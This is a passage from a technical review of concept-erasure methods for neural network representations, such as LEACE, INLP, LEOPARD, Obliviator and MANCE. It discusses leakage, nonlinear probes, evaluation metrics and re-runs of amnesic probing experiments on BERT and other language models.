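A concept can pass all of these checks and still be easy to predict among inputs with the same task label. Suppose the task label t and the concept label z each take the values 1 and −1 equally often and agree 80% of the time, and the trunk produces the vector (t, z). LEACE turns this into (t − 0.6z, 0). When t is 1, the first coordinate is 0.4 if z is 1 and 1.6 if z is −1. When t is −1, it is −1.6 if z is 1 and −0.4 if z is −1. The average over all inputs with z = 1 is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and the average for z = −1 is also 0. The concept is therefore linearly guarded overall, but anyone who knows t can work out z exactly from the first coordinate.

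Because the labels tend to agree, t averages 0.6 when z is 1 and −0.6 when z is −1. After LEACE, a coordinate that keeps t can have the same average for both values of z only if something that depends on z cancels this difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves the general result for two-class labels. If the task and the concept are correlated, and the average vectors of the two task classes still differ after complete linear erasure, then a linear probe can detect the concept within at least one task class.

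The researchers tested concept erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The researchers call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information about the tube in the image's vector that the diagnosis doesn't already provide.

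The experiment compared LEACE with TC-LEACE, a variant that equalizes, within each diagnosis, the average representations of images with and without a tube. TC-LEACE deletes up to two directions instead of one. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the tube figures come from whichever probe, linear or nonlinear, did better on validation data.

| AUROC on new patients | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
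|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vector alone predicts the tube less well than the diagnosis does (0.804 against 0.886). But the second row shows that the vectors still add information about treatment, because they distinguish patients with the same diagnosis.

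TC-LEACE did no better on that measure, but it preserved much more of the information a linear probe needs to detect a collapsed lung. The researchers also fitted each eraser on the same vectors they tested, which removes the problem of estimating averages for new patients. In this analysis, a linear probe that also received the diagnosis had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The unavoidable linear leakage therefore exists but is small in this case, and nonlinear information accounts for most of the 0.771. The within-diagnosis figures are less certain than the others because each test set had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung.

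Some edits add conditional leakage. If the trunk's output were just t, it would contain nothing about z beyond the task label. The variant of LEACE that uses each input's true concept label would change t into t − 0.6z. Anyone who knows t could then recover z from the edited output, which they couldn't do before. An eraser of this kind, proposed for medical images, raised the AUROC of a nonlinear probe within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 in tests on vectors from three image models.

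Ravfogel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training each INLP probe on biographies from a single profession, with about eleven rounds per profession on average. The corresponding check is to train a new probe for each profession and report the results separately, because an average could hide a profession where gender is still easy to predict.

### Traces that no weighted sum detects

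A nonlinear head may be able to compute the concept from the edited vector without being given t. In the example with t − 0.6z, a small network can do this because the sign of the number gives t, and t and the number's size together give z.

An even simpler case needs no task label. Suppose one coordinate has a normal distribution with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in class 0 and 3 in class 1. The means are equal, so the concept is linearly guarded. But values far from zero are much more likely to come from class 1. If the classes are equally common, the best rule is to answer "class 1" whenever the value is more than 1.57 from zero. This rule is correct 74% of the time. A head with two ReLU units can apply it, because max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) is the distance from zero.

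Linear erasers often leave traces of the concept that nonlinear probes can detect. After INLP, for example, a small neural network could still recover gender from GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy. In the face experiments in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, linear probes were close to chance on new photographs after LEACE, but nonlinear probes had average AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903. Among faces with the same task label, the nonlinear probes kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance.

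### Erasers for nonlinear probes

An orthogonal projection can also remove nonlinear traces if it deletes enough directions. In Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, the method is LEOPARD, which looks for a subspace in which the classes have the same distribution, not just the same average. It measures the difference between two classes by the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

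MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)],

where x and x′ are random members of one class, y and y′ are random members of the other, and s is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. If members of the same class tend to be more similar than members of different classes, the result is positive. With the Gaussian similarity that the method uses, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it would detect the unequal spreads in the last example.

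LEOPARD adjusts the subspace by gradient descent to reduce this difference. The better version first removes the linear information with an orthogonal form of LEACE. The researchers state how many dimensions they keep, so k is the total number of dimensions minus that number.

| Data and concept | k | Nonlinear probe for the concept (accuracy) | Chance | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
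| GloVe, gender (two classes) | 175 of 300 | 100% → 51.8% | 50% | correlation with human similarity ratings: 0.70 → 0.64 |
| Biographies, gender | 618 of 768 | 99.4% → 55.9% | 53.5% | profession: 80.0% → 65.5% |
| Biographies, gender | 718 of 768 | 99.4% → 54.1% | 53.5% | profession: 80.0% → 54.1% |
| Tweets, dialect | 285 of 300 | 88.0% → 57.2% | 50% | sentiment: 75.8% → 70.2% |

For the biographies, removing one direction is enough to prevent any linear predictor from recovering gender, but a nonlinear probe still predicted it slightly better than chance after LEOPARD removed 618. Removing the last 100 of those lowered gender accuracy by less than two points and profession accuracy by more than eleven. Some of the loss in profession accuracy may be unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated, but LEOPARD doesn't use profession labels, so it can't be optimized to preserve profession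 information.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a series of small networks instead of a projection to transform the vectors gradually. They train each network to lower the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) between its output and the concept, while keeping it high between the output and the original vector and, if labels are available, between the output and the task. For linear features, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix, so it is zero exactly when the linear test for erasure succeeds. Kernels extend this sum to covariances between nonlinear features, and with suitable kernels it is zero only if the vector and the concept are statistically independent.

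In tests on biographies and tweets, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of several kinds of nonlinear probe to chance. The best earlier method left accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance on vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on vectors from the ordinary model. How much useful information Obliviator removed along with the concept depended on the task and the labels. It erased dialect from tweets with little loss when guided by sentiment labels, but lost noticeably more without task labels. The loss was also smaller with vectors from newer language models, so it depends partly on how a model arranges its information and not only on the correlation between the concept and task labels.

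Avitan and colleagues obtained less favourable results for Obliviator when they limited how much an eraser could damage other concepts. They tested 13 language models with three concepts: sycophancy, gender, and whether a response was safe. For each concept they also tracked a second one that should survive, such as profession when erasing gender. When accuracy on the second concept could fall by at most one point, Obliviator reduced accuracy on the erased concept to chance in 13 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. With a limit of ten points, it did so in 17.

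The erasure method MANCE is based on the assumption that a network's natural vectors occupy only a small, curved part of the space, and that moving a vector outside it damages other information. MANCE trains a nonlinear probe to predict the concept, then finds the direction to move each vector that makes the concept harder to predict. It keeps only the part of that move along directions in which the vector's nearest neighbours also vary, and limits the move's length to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. It repeats the move many times and retrains the probe every eight rounds.

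The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. This would remove the coordinate in the example with unequal spreads. The figures below are the average number of points by which a fresh nonlinear probe beat always guessing the most common answer. They cover only the combinations in which the method stayed within the damage limit, and the number of these combinations is in brackets.

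| Method | At most 1 point of damage | At most 3 points of damage |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and the two variance directions | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

MANCE++ is clearly more effective than the linear methods, but its scores of zero are probably too optimistic. The researchers chose each method's best round using the same test examples that supply the final figures. A method with many rounds has many chances to score close to zero by luck, while LEACE has only one. The fresh probe was also a small network similar to those MANCE trains during the erasure, and a different kind might find more of the concept. A version without the restriction to the neighbours' directions left 5.7 to 10 points, which seems to support the assumption about natural vectors, but it also dropped the limit on how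 far each vector could move, so either change could explain the difference.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, start from a guarantee. An encoder turns the original vector X into an erased vector Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the concept label C. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between Z and C. The decoder receives the label separately, so Z doesn't need to contain it. If Z is independent of C, the information it keeps about X is

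I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about X given the variables after the bar. If the decoder can rebuild X exactly, the last term is zero, and Z keeps everything about X except what the concept label itself supplies. No representation that is independent of C can keep more.

The guarantee describes an ideal result that training may not reach. It also assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of the concept, which isn't true of gender and profession. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no method can then erase the concept fully and preserve everything else. In a simulation, they found that small violations of this assumption caused only small losses. On the biographies, their method kept more information about profession than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage, even when only Obliviator had profession labels.

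These methods suit a developer who can train a new head on the erased vectors, but they are harder to use for studying an existing head. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so a frozen head may be unable to accept it. The encoder in the method by Simai and colleagues also produces vectors in a new space. Their decoder can map these vectors back to the original space, but only by adding a value for the concept, which replaces the concept instead of removing it. LEOPARD and MANCE edit vectors within the original space, so a frozen head can still process the result.

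### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose standard measures for how well an edit removes a concept and how much else it changes. They train validation probes on unedited vectors, using different data from the eraser's, and apply them to the edited ones. For a two-class concept, completeness is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

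where p is the probability that the probe gives to one of the classes. It is 1 if the probe is undecided and 0 if it is certain, and the researchers average it over all test inputs. With more classes, they measure the distance from equal probabilities for all of them.

Selectivity measures how well the edit preserves a second concept that it should leave unchanged. It is 1 minus the fraction obtained by dividing the change in the probabilities from that concept's probe by the largest possible change. If the probability of one class falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

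The test used BERT's last layer and sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to supply a verb. The concept to erase was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the concept to preserve was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Each method's strength was chosen to maximise its reliability.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
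|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, k = 8 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, k = 33 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses INLP's probes but moves each vector to the opposite side of their decision boundaries, so that a singular subject looks plural. Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a concept is more reliable than removing it.

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE may come from the validation probe's errors rather than from two thirds of the concept still being there. The probe learned from vectors that always had a singular or plural subject, so on a vector with neither, it may give a confident answer unrelated to the true one. If it gave probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01 at random, completeness would be 0.02 even though the concept was completely gone. Canby and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, since the subject of an English sentence always has a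 number. A fresh probe could show whether the concept remains, because it would do no better than chance if the validation probe's answers were random.

A validation probe can still indicate how a frozen head may respond to the edit, because both have fixed weights fitted to the original vectors. If the probe makes confident predictions on the edited vectors, the head may also produce outputs as if the concept had a definite value. Completeness is therefore a better measure of how the edit affects an existing probe or head than of how much information remains.

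### Matching the probe to the head

Which probes must fail to recover the concept depends on what takes the representation as input after the edit. If the aim is to find out whether a head uses the concept, the probes should be at least as strong as the head. Otherwise the head might recover the concept from traces the probes missed, and its unchanged output would wrongly suggest that it doesn't use the concept.

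A linear probe is enough to check the score of a linear head. It isn't enough if the head then uses its scores to choose among many options, because the choice can reveal a concept that no linear probe detects. Leela's value head has a hidden layer with ReLU units, so a suitable probe has the same architecture with new random weights and is trained to predict king safety instead of the result of the game. Its policy head combines the vectors of two squares, so the probe needs both vectors and a way to multiply them. If the edit is in the middle of the trunk, the check must also account for what all the later layers can compute. A researcher can either train a probe of similar depth or rerun the network and train new probes at each later layer, where a nonlinear trace of the concept may have become linear.

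A probe with the same architecture as the head can still be weaker, because a chess network trains on many millions of positions and the probe may have only a few thousand. The calibration by Jin and colleagues showed that a probe with too little data can miss most of a signal that an ideal one would find. It is therefore worth training the probe from several random starting points, on increasing amounts of data until its score levels off, and testing it within each class of the head's task.

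If a probe this strong can't recover the concept, the head probably can't either. The head may be unable to recover it even when the probe can, because the head's weights are fixed while the probe is trained after the edit. When the probe succeeds, a researcher therefore has to choose between deleting more and accepting an incomplete erasure. Using a much stronger probe than the head requires can also lead to removing useful information. For the biographies, bringing a nonlinear probe close to chance meant deleting 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, along with much of the information about profession. A linear head can't use most of the gender information that those extra deletions remove, but losing the information about profession can lower its scores.

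## Erasing linguistic concepts from language models

Amnesic probing erases a concept from an internal vector of a trained network, then runs the rest of the network with its weights frozen to test whether the network uses that concept. Elazar and colleagues introduced the method to find out which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. When other researchers later repeated the experiments with erasers that delete far fewer directions, most of the effects shrank.

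### The design

BERT was trained to fill in missing words. It receives a sentence in which a marker replaces a word, computes a vector of 768 numbers at every position, and passes the marker's vector to a head that assigns a probability to each of about 30,000 words and word fragments. Elazar and colleagues fitted INLP to last-layer vectors from 100,000 words of labelled text, stopping when a new probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They then applied the projection to the frozen head's input and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones.

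They erased six concepts in separate experiments. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, such as noun and verb, and fine-grained part of speech has 45. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. A named-entity label marks names, such as those of people and places. The last two concepts are whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

Each experiment had a masked and an unmasked version. In the masked version, BERT has to infer the word from its context, and it is right 57% of the time. In the unmasked version, the word is in the input, so the task is close to copying, and BERT is right 94% of the time. Most probing studies use unmasked vectors, although BERT's training relied mainly on masked words.

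Accuracy records only whether the correct word comes first. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares all the probabilities. With p for the probabilities before the edit and q for those after it,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose the head gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the edit changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. Accuracy stays the same, because "cat" is still more probable. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it has no upper limit.

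Two controls help interpret a drop in accuracy. The first deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions, to show how much damage an arbitrary edit of that size does. The second, which Elazar and colleagues call selectivity, tests whether the edit removed more than the concept. It appends 32 numbers that encode the word's true label to each edited vector and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the label can make up for whatever the edit removed.

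### The first results

These results are for unmasked words, in percent. Before any edit, accuracy at predicting words was 94.1% for the first three concepts and 94.0% for the others, which came from a different dataset.

| Erased concept | Directions counted | Probe before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Random control | True label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
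| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse part of speech gave the clearest result. It lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by less than five. The divergence was 3.21 after the erasure and 0.36 after the random deletion.

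The errors were also of the kind expected from removing the concept. In the masked version, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions such as "and" from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the head predicted a noun or a verb for 200 before the edit and for 3,982 after it. In one sentence, it predicted "rotate" in place of "and". Random damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and accuracy on determiners did not fall in the random control.

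The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret because the random control did almost as much damage as the erasure. Deleting any 738 of the 768 directions leaves only 30 for the head to use.

The selectivity control is inconclusive, because retraining also lets the output layer adapt to the edited vectors. In the masked version, erasing dependency labels removed the entire vector, so the retrained layer had only the true label to use, and it predicted 20.5% of words correctly. In the unmasked version, it predicted 73.8% correctly. The label can explain only part of that accuracy, so the edited vectors must still have contained much information about the word, which the frozen head, at 7.1% accuracy, was unable to use.

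Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower BERT's accuracy, although a probe could find them easily. Elazar and colleagues took this as their main evidence that a network may encode a concept without using it, at least in its last layer. The masked results are less clear, because erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while the random control lowered it only to 57.3%. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected if BERT made some use of phrase ends.

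The six concepts in the table have the same order whether we sort them by the number of deleted directions or by the loss of accuracy. The table therefore can't show how the concepts rank in importance, and Elazar and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### 820 directions in 768 dimensions

For dependency labels in the masked version, Elazar and colleagues report 820 deleted directions. This is the number of weight vectors that INLP trained, 41 in each of 20 rounds. These vectors can overlap, and the rank of the erased subspace must be lower than 820 because BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates.

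Random directions hardly overlap in this way, and any 768 of them almost certainly span the whole space. Removing 820 of them in a control therefore reduces every vector to zero, and the head gives the same answer for every input. Its accuracy in this control was 4.67%, presumably the share of cases in which that answer is right. Erasing dependency labels gave the same accuracy and divergence (7.77), so INLP had deleted everything in that run too.

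The mismatch matters more in the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. For dependency labels in unmasked text, they counted 779 INLP directions and used the same number of random ones. Accuracy was 8.7% after INLP and 4.67% after the random control, the same as for a head with no input. The random control also did more harm than INLP for fine-grained part of speech. They concluded that INLP could not establish a causal link for either property.

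Their measurements suggest that the control removed too many directions. The 779 INLP directions lowered the rank of the test vectors by only 629, from 739 to 110. They also report the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors, which should be close to √(1 − k/768) for a projection that deletes k random directions. This formula gives 0.83 for k = 240 and 0.06 for k = 765, and they report 0.83 and 0.05. For 779 random directions they report −0.04, which is impossible for an exact orthogonal projection because xᵀPx is never negative. It must be rounding noise in vectors that should be zero. After INLP the similarity was 0.31, so part of the vectors remained.

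A fair control would have deleted about 630 to 660 random directions. In the original experiments, deleting 585 random directions reduced accuracy to 56.5%, and deleting 738 reduced it to 12.3%. The fair control's accuracy would probably fall between these figures, above INLP's 8.7%, so INLP may affect dependency labels more than a random edit of the same rank does. But both edits leave so little of the vector that comparing them is a poor way to learn about the concept.

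### Re-runs with smaller edits

Deleting fewer directions is a better solution. The part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE* applied INLP and LEACE to one layer at a time on unmasked text, then ran the remaining layers. LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. INLP affected word prediction most when applied to layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

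Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak at layer 11 in unmasked text, so this result doesn't reverse the earlier findings. They compared the erasure with deleting an equal number of random directions, and the difference at layer 11 was 41 points. The random control in *LEACE* deleted only 18 directions, so it doesn't show how much of INLP's effect at layer 6 came from deleting 360 directions of any kind. The two studies therefore agree on the layer once the size of the edit is taken into account.

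Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the full procedure with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They covered the two part-of-speech concepts and dependency labels, but not named entities or phrase boundaries, because the original data for those was unavailable. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent, with the random control in brackets. Before erasure, accuracy was 94.1% for unmasked words and 57.0% for masked ones.

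| Erased concept | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label, unmasked | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine-grained part of speech, unmasked | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech, unmasked | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |
| Dependency label, masked | 17.0 (9.2) | 44.6 (56.7) | 48.2 (56.5) |
| Fine-grained part of speech, masked | 13.9 (4.7) | 34.2 (56.7) | 37.6 (56.6) |
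| Coarse part of speech, masked | 33.3 (54.3) | 48.6 (56.9) | 50.4 (56.7) |

With the two newer erasers, the random controls do almost no harm, and erasing any of the concepts has a much larger effect. These effects are still much smaller than INLP's. Erasing dependency labels from unmasked text lowers performance by 7 or 15 points, compared with 85 for INLP. The largest effect now comes from erasing fine-grained part of speech rather than dependency labels.

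Mean projection and LEACE also changed the vectors less than INLP did. After dependency labels were erased, the average cosine similarity to the original vectors was 0.83 with mean projection, 0.92 with LEACE and 0.31 with INLP. The rank measurements are less reliable. The measured rank fell by only 12 with mean projection, which should have removed up to 40 dimensions for 41 labels, and for coarse part of speech it rose by 17. A linear map cannot raise the rank of a set of vectors, so numerical error must have affected the measurement.

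After the true dependency labels were restored and the output layer was retrained, accuracy was 96.8% with mean projection, 96.6% with LEACE and 87.1% with INLP. This is consistent with the smaller edits preserving more of the other information, though the retraining again makes the figures hard to interpret on their own.

Mean projection and LEACE both aim to equalise the class averages, so differences between their results, such as 79.5% against 86.8%, come from where they put the edited vectors. They don't mean that one method removed more of the concept. Neither figure measures how much BERT relies on dependency labels in general. All the figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from repeated runs.

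### The concept is still in the chosen word

After mean projection, a linear probe identified the coarse part of speech of unmasked words with 24% accuracy, below the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. But the head output the correct word 87% of the time. A reader can nearly always tell the part of speech from the correct word, since "the" is a determiner and "and" is a conjunction. Anyone who sees the head's output can therefore usually recover the supposedly erased concept.

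As with the biographies, a choice among many options can reveal a concept that no linear probe detects. The experiment therefore shows how the head behaves without the differences between the class averages, not how BERT would behave without part-of-speech information.

Some effect was also inevitable. Elazar and colleagues treat the head as linear, so LEACE must change any score that correlates with part of speech. For example, any good word predictor scores "the" higher on average at determiners than elsewhere. Edits to earlier layers are therefore more informative about how the network works, because the network still has to process the edited vectors.

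### Erasing the answer without changing the output

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which concepts the answer depends on. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs only in a noun. "Every dog barks" implies "every poodle barks", but "some dog barks" doesn't imply "some poodle barks". The answer depends on how the two nouns are related (here, a poodle is a kind of dog) and on the context's monotonicity, which is whether it allows a noun to be replaced with a more specific one or a more general one.

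INLP was run on the last-layer vector that the classification head receives. Before this edit, one version of RoBERTa answered 79.8% of the questions correctly.

| Erased concept | Linear probe (accuracy) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the nouns | 80.6% → 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% → 41.4% | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5% → 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1% → 40.6% | −1.6 |

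The usual reasoning implies that this network uses neither of the two concepts that determine the answer, and barely uses the answer itself. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that an unchanged output is not evidence that a network ignores a concept. They suggest that INLP removed too few dimensions and that the vectors contain the same information many times over. They criticize the original conclusion about phrase boundaries on the same grounds, since it also rests on a concept with few classes.

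The last row suggests a further explanation. A linear head that chose between two answers would itself be a linear classifier for the correct answer, so it couldn't beat chance on the edited vectors if no linear classifier could. Yet accuracy stayed at 78%. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final layer as linear, but RoBERTa's standard classification head has a hidden layer before it, and models of this kind usually choose among three answers. Both features can let a head recover information that linear probes miss. If that happened here, INLP left the answer available to the head, and the result is only weak evidence about whether the head used it.

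Results varied among the other networks. Erasing the correct answer lowered the score of a second version of RoBERTa by 16.5 points. In two BERT models, the same procedure, INLP, changed the probe's accuracy by less than half a point, so it had removed nothing the probe could measure, and the models' unchanged output is unsurprising.

The random control was little help in this setting. RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so deleting 20 random directions removes on average only 2% of the squared length of any direction the head depends on. Rozanova and colleagues found that deleting a few random directions never mattered. An edit that does more harm than this control has passed only a very easy test, and an edit that does no harm looks the same as the control whether or not the network uses the concept. Controls matched for how much the network uses a subspace provide a stricter test.

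When more directions are deleted, the harm done by a random control depends heavily on the task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deleted 256 random directions from 768-dimensional layers of the language model Pythia-160M. This reduced performance by 2% of its original value on a task that required tracking whether a count was odd or even, and by 42% on a task with nested brackets. A control on one task therefore can't replace a control on another.

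Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse edit, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found, so the head receives UUᵀx instead of x − UUᵀx. Accuracy rose steeply and steadily as they added directions for the correct answer, or for both concepts together. The directions for the relation between the nouns did almost as well, but those for monotonicity were not clearly better than random ones. Random directions gave erratic results, and in some cases as few as three restored the original accuracy. The steep rise shows that the INLP directions are sufficient for the head to produce good answers, but not that they are necessary, because other directions may contain the same information.

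### A concept the task requires

A null result would be more convincing if the same method could detect an effect where one must exist. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) provide such a case in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They tested BERT on choosing between verb forms such as "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies". Choosing reliably requires information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and BERT does well, so it must use this information somewhere.

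INLP did detect BERT's use of number. Erasing number from the subject's vector at any layer up to the eighth lowered accuracy. Erasing it from the vector at the missing verb's position lowered accuracy only from about the ninth layer on. Attention probably copies the subject's number to the verb's position in the earlier layers, after which the subject's vector no longer matters. An experiment that edited only the subject's last-layer vector would have found no effect and wrongly suggested that BERT doesn't use number.

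As a control, Lasri and colleagues also fitted one eraser to nouns and another to verbs, and applied each to the other kind of word. The verb eraser did no harm at the subject's position, and the noun eraser did none at the verb's. Because each eraser removes directions that BERT uses elsewhere, this control is more informative than removing random directions. The results also show that BERT stores the grammatical number of nouns and verbs in different subspaces.

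Blocking attention over a range of layers showed how information about the subject reaches the verb. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject, and by up to 40 points when no position could. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

Erasing a concept with few classes can have a measurable effect, as it does for grammatical number, which has only two classes, like phrase boundaries. Researchers measure different outcomes for the two concepts. The choice between two verb forms depends directly on number, while most words in a text are easy to predict without knowing where phrases begin. A small effect on a few words can disappear in an average over all of them.

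Canby and colleagues used the same agreement task, on which BERT's original accuracy was 98.6%. AlterRep, which swaps singular and plural instead of deleting number, reduced accuracy to nearly zero at most settings, a much larger effect than INLP or RLACE had. The researchers see this as a sign that AlterRep is more reliable. But the two kinds of edit should have different effects even if both work perfectly, because a network with singular and plural swapped should nearly always choose the wrong verb, whereas one with no information about number should be right about half the time.

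### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing erases the concept at each layer in turn, so the network has less chance to use the concept before an edit or rebuild it afterwards. INLP removes too much from the representation for this purpose. According to *LEACE*, applying INLP at several layers makes a language model output gibberish.

*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from seven language models that predict the next piece of text, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and as many to test them. A tagging program supplied the part-of-speech labels. The table gives the models' average loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL stands for Spectral Attribute Removal. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone.

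| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
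| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss by about one bit per byte. For a five-letter word, this lowers the correct word's probability by a factor of about 37 on average. Deleting the same number of random directions at every layer made no difference. *LEACE* concludes that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

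LEACE too may overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. A model without that information could still predict words from their frequencies. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this baseline after LEACE, so the edit must have done more than remove the concept from them. One possible reason is that small distortions build up across layers until the later ones receive vectors unlike any in training. Part of the difference between LEACE and SAL may also arise because LEACE restores the average vector and SAL doesn't.

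The scrubbing was also incomplete. *LEACE* applied the erasers to each block's input, just after normalisation. In these models, the skip connections start before the normalisation, so they carry an unedited copy of the vector past each block. No block could read the concept linearly from its input, but some of it may have reached the output head through the skip connections.

Phrase boundaries had no effect in BERT's last layer, but they did matter in a scrubbing experiment in Kumon and Yanaka's *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). They trained a small transformer, with three encoder and three decoder layers, to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. In the test sentences, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the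 room a hat". The network translated 47% of the test sentences correctly, and a subnetwork the researchers isolated by pruning translated 91% correctly.

Scrubbing the labels for where phrases begin and end greatly reduced the full network's accuracy and brought the pruned network's close to zero. The same happened when the task was to turn sentences into logical formulas. One wrong word makes a whole translation count as wrong, so moderate damage can look like total failure. The result shows that a transformer can depend on phrase boundaries, and that an experiment limited to the last layer might not detect this. It doesn't show that BERT uses phrase boundaries, because the network and the task are very different from BERT's.

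### Which of the original conclusions survive

The conclusion that part of speech matters for predicting words has held up best. It holds for three erasers, in both masked and unmasked text, and random controls do almost no harm. But the effect of erasing coarse part of speech in unmasked text fell from 32 points to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The finding that erasure harms function words most has also held up. In the re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with either of the newer erasers, while accuracy on verbs did not change. The exact figure for determiners is uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34.

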